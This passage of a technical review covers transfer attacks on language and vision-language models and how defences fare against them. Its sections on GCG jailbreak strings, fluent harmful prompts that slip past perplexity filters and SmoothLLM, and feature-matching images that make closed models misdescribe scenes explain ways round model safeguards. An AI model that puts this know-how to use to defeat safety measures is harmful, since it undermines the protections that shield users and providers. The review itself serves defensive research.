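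An attacker could also expose PubDef by copying the model, without a leak, though probably less completely. If attacks built on a copy left PubDef with 40% accuracy (an illustrative figure) and the adversarially trained model still had 58.04%, the break-even chance would be about 52%.

On ImageNet, the break-even chance depends heavily on a disputed baseline. It is about 43% if PubDef's accuracy under transfer attacks is 63.0% and adversarial training's is 36.2%. This calculation uses the 35.0% white-box accuracy that Djilani and colleagues reported for a robust ResNet-50 at 4/255. But the 36.2% may also be a white-box result, as explained earlier. If the adversarially trained model has about 55% accuracy under transfer attacks, the break-even chance falls to about 19%.

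These figures count only attacked images. PubDef is also 10.8 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so if fewer than about 16% of inputs are attacks, it gives more correct answers overall even when the weights are certain to leak. That advantage matters less when attacks cause greater harm. If 1% of inputs are attacks and each mistake on an attacked image does 100 times as much damage as a mistake on a clean image, PubDef is the better choice only while the chance of a leak is below about 39%.

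## Transfer attacks on language and vision-language models

Language models accept text, and vision-language models also accept images. An attacker can craft either kind of input on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and submit it to a commercial service. Text defences published in 2023 work well against machine-generated gibberish, but in later tests they were much less effective against harmful requests in ordinary language. Images altered using public models make closed commercial models describe the wrong scene most of the time, and JPEG compression barely reduces the success rate.

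### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can't change a token slightly, the way they can raise a pixel value by 1/255, and has to swap it for another token. The gradient only roughly indicates which swaps would help, so the attacker has to try many. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated that this takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking images. They tested defences against GCG, an attack that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a 20-token string to a request, and finding that string took 513,000 model evaluations.

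There is also no agreed perturbation budget. Image experiments limit the change to each pixel so that people won't notice it, but people don't usually check the prompts that reach a chatbot. Jain and colleagues therefore propose limiting the attacker's computing power instead.

Scoring is also harder, because most attacks in these studies try to make a model comply with a harmful request that it should refuse, and researchers have to judge whether the answer complies. They look for set phrases, train a classifier or ask another language model, but these judges make mistakes. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that models often answered garbled prompts by saying that the question was a series of unrelated words, and that several judges counted this as a successful attack.

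Adversarial strings crafted on open models have worked on commercial chatbots, though researchers disagree about how widely they transfer. Some models comply with harmful requests even without an attack, much as image classifiers make mistakes on clean images, so an attack's success rate means little without the compliance rate for the same requests unaltered.

### Filtering and rewriting prompts

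GCG's strings look like gibberish, so a language model finds them very improbable. A perplexity filter uses this to reject them. For a prompt of n tokens, it calculates

log PPL = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ)

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a prompt has 30 tokens like that, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with a probability of 1/5,000 each. The gibberish alone has a perplexity of 5,000, but the whole prompt has one of only about 182. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by checking short stretches of text, such as ten tokens, separately.

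Jain and colleagues tested both versions with five small open models. The plain filter caught at least 99% of the attacked prompts, and the windowed one caught them all. On average, the plain filter also rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one rejected 8.9%. If 100 of a million daily prompts were attacks, as in the earlier image-detection example, the plain filter would raise about 63,000 false alarms a day.

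The researchers then changed the attack to favour low perplexity as well. The best version succeeded on 52% of requests, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. Image attackers usually meet two such goals at once without much trouble. The researchers attributed the filter's resistance to the weakness of current methods for optimising text, and warned that better methods could change the result.

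Two other defences alter the prompt, as JPEG compression alters an image. Paraphrasing asks a second language model to reword the prompt, which usually drops the gibberish. Retokenisation keeps the characters but splits them into different tokens, for example "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Attack, retokenised |
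|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | not tested | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed almost the whole effect of the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco, but the attackers had crafted the strings on those two models, so these results don't measure transfer. On the models not used to craft the strings, the attack raised the success rate by one percentage point for Alpaca and lowered it by eight for Falcon. The experiment shows that paraphrasing disrupts the strings on the models where they work best, but there was almost no successful transfer for paraphrasing to stop.

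Paraphrasing and retokenisation both make ordinary answers worse. Paraphrasing lowered scores on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of answer quality, by about 10% to 15%. Retokenisation lowered Vicuna's score from 54.4% to 47.6% and made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests that contained no attack.

Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with the paraphraser's weights can get an adversarial string through it intact. They expect this to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret. An attacker who stole the language model's own weights could instead fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, which is simpler and makes adversarial prompts unnecessary.

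### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing to text. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and collects the model's answer to every copy. A judge marks each answer as harmful or not, and the service returns an answer from the majority. Robey and colleagues built the defence on their finding that changing a tenth of the characters in a GCG string could cut its success rate to below 1%.

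Let α be the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack. If the copies are independent, the vote defeats it with probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, for an even N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the vote stops the attack 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, it does so only 15% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting amplifies whatever happens to most of the copies.

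To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added string change, and works otherwise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) instead assumes that a small share of the heavily altered strings still work. Both guarantees apply only to attacks that depend on a fragile string.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt with random character swaps. With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, the rates were 13.9% and 3.1%. An attack designed for SmoothLLM did no better than the original GCG. The attackers had to craft it on a smoothed stand-in because they couldn't calculate gradients through the defence. A better method might still succeed.

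PAIR uses a language model to write fluent attack prompts. SmoothLLM cut its success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence also multiplies the computation for each answer by N, the number of altered copies of the prompt, and can reduce quality. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no harm matched the undefended model on an instruction-following test.

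### Tests on fluent prompts

The 2023 results depended heavily on the attacks containing gibberish. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) tested several defences on prompts unlike those used to develop them. SmoothLLM caught 55.9% of the attacks, but only 9.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. The perplexity filter caught 0.3% of the attacks. The reported accuracies imply that about 3.5% of the prompts were attacks. They also imply that SmoothLLM flagged about 19% of the harmless prompts and the perplexity filter about 15%, so the filter was more likely to flag a harmless prompt than an attack.

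In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) examined why such defences fail. They tested six defences on six open-weight models, using 100 fluent prompts from public sources. The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 trials. SmoothLLM changes characters at random to disrupt attacks, but in one case study this made the attacks more successful. Another defence deletes words from the end of a prompt and checks what remains, but the attacks' success rate stayed the same however much it deleted.

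These prompts carry their harmful content in their meaning, so they have no improbable string to detect and no fragile part that changing a few characters would break. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes rewording prompts instead of adding character noise, but this runs into the same difficulty because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Pratap and colleagues examined that method and concluded that its assumptions failed too. Within each type of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence.

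Nobody optimised these prompts on a surrogate for the audit, so they aren't transfer attacks in the sense used for images. They still limit the value of the filters, since an attacker whose gibberish prompts are blocked can switch to ordinary language, which takes no gradients and little compute.

### Adversarial training of language models

Jain and colleagues also ran an early test of adversarial training against strings from open-weight surrogates, but in a weakened form. Crafting one string can take hours, even on several graphics processors, so they couldn't craft new ones at every training step. They instead mixed harmful requests written by people into the training data and taught the model to refuse them. They then attacked it with the strings crafted on Vicuna and Guanaco:

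| Training | Complies, no attack | Complies, attacked | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| Harmful requests mixed in from the start | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Harmful requests added to finished Alpaca | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The training hardly changed the result under attack. But the test is a weak measure of robustness, because the training had not taught the models to refuse. All three complied with most harmful requests even without an attack, which left almost no refusals for the attack to overcome. The training also included no optimised strings, so the result can't be compared with the success of adversarial training on images.

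### Pictures that closed models misdescribe

A vision-language model usually passes an image through an encoder, which turns it into a list of features. A connector then converts the features into input for the language model. Many developers use a public encoder such as CLIP, or one trained in a similar way, so an attacker can use public encoders as surrogates without knowing anything about the target's language model.

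Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered one photograph so that models would describe it as a second, unrelated one. They used five surrogates: three versions of CLIP, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The budget was 16/255, with 300 steps. The central part of the attack solves

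minimise over δ: Σ wₘ · [1 − cos(gₘ(x + δ), gₘ(x′))], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where gₘ is the m-th encoder, wₘ its weight, x the original image and x′ the second one. This resembles the attack on classifiers built from a public base model, except that the attacker doesn't know which encoder the target uses. The full method, IAU-FOA, also matches features of smaller regions and varies the brightness and colour balance while crafting the image.

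To score the attack, the researchers asked the target to describe the altered image and the second photograph in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as success. The table compares the attack's success rates on 1,000 image pairs per model with those of MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on average. Both attacks used the same surrogates, budget and number of steps.

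| Closed model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

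Ordinary mistakes don't inflate these success rates, unlike those in the classifier benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The weakest attack, COA, succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs across the six models in the main test, so unrelated descriptions almost never pass by accident. However, the rule accepts partial matches, and IAU-FOA's similarity rating on those models averaged only 0.60.

All five surrogates are openly available, and crafting the images required no queries to the closed models. Measures to stop people from copying commercial models would not have affected these attacks.

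### Descriptions after compression and purification

Jia and colleagues repeated the test with several defences in place, using 100 image pairs for each of the six models from their main comparison. The defences included median filtering, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and two learned purifiers, ComDefend and DISCO.

| Defence | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
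|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Bit depth reduced to 4 bits | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filtering | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 38.2% | 58.7% |

JPEG compression stopped only about 6% of the IAU-FOA attacks that would otherwise have worked, and DISCO stopped 31%. The median filter, which needs no trained network, did nearly as well as DISCO. Against the weaker MPCAttack, DISCO and the median filter each stopped about 45% of the otherwise successful attacks.

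The undefended rate of 85.5% is higher than IAU-FOA's average of 75.0% on the full 1,000 pairs. The researchers seem to have chosen the attack's settings on the same 100 pairs, which may have favoured the attack, so the relative reductions are more informative than the rates. A blocked attack also doesn't guarantee a correct description, because the score only shows that the answer no longer resembles the second photograph. A blurred image could produce a vague or wrong answer that still counts as a success for the defence.

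Compression and purification did somewhat better against a different attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports an average success rate of 43.25% on a set of open and closed vision-language models. JPEG compression reduced this to 29.39%, and DiffPure reduced it to 25.83%. Success rates varied widely between models. After JPEG compression, the rate was 74.4% on OpenFlamingo, an open model, but 8.4% on GPT-4o.

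The same paper mentions adversarial training of the image encoder as another possible defence but didn't test it. It notes that this takes a lot of data and computing power, and that the gains often don't fully carry over to the complete vision-language model.

### Why another kind of image attack barely transferred

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) reached a very different result with over 40 open models. They looked for a single image that would make a model comply with many harmful requests. Every image worked on the model used to craft it, but had little or no effect on others. Crafting an image on eight models at once didn't help. They could set each pixel to any value, so a tight limit on pixel changes can't explain the failure.

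Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, probably because they optimised the language model's answers directly, so the images could exploit quirks of one particular connector and language model. Jia and colleagues instead changed the features the encoder produces from the picture, so a language model that interprets those features correctly will describe the wrong scene.

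Their tests on closely related models support this explanation. The models shared the same encoder, language model and initial connector, but some were trained on additional data. An image crafted on one model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was crafted on. Training the connector first, with the language model fixed, prevented transfer altogether. An image crafted on eight very similar models transferred almost fully to a ninth, unless the ninth had this two-stage training.

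Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may also give the attacker too many options. By their figures, a 20-token string has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible versions, while a 512-by-512-pixel colour image has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. The search can therefore easily find an image that works on the chosen models and on no others. IAU-FOA narrows the search by keeping the image close to a real photograph, varying its colours and matching several encoders at once.

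The scoring rules also differ. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful if two descriptions roughly match, while Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and how useful the answers were. The difference in scoring probably matters less than the attack's goal, because an image that barely changes another model's answers would fail under either rule. Neither study changed the goal while keeping the models and scoring fixed. Running the feature-matching attack on the open models from the 2024 study would test the explanation directly.
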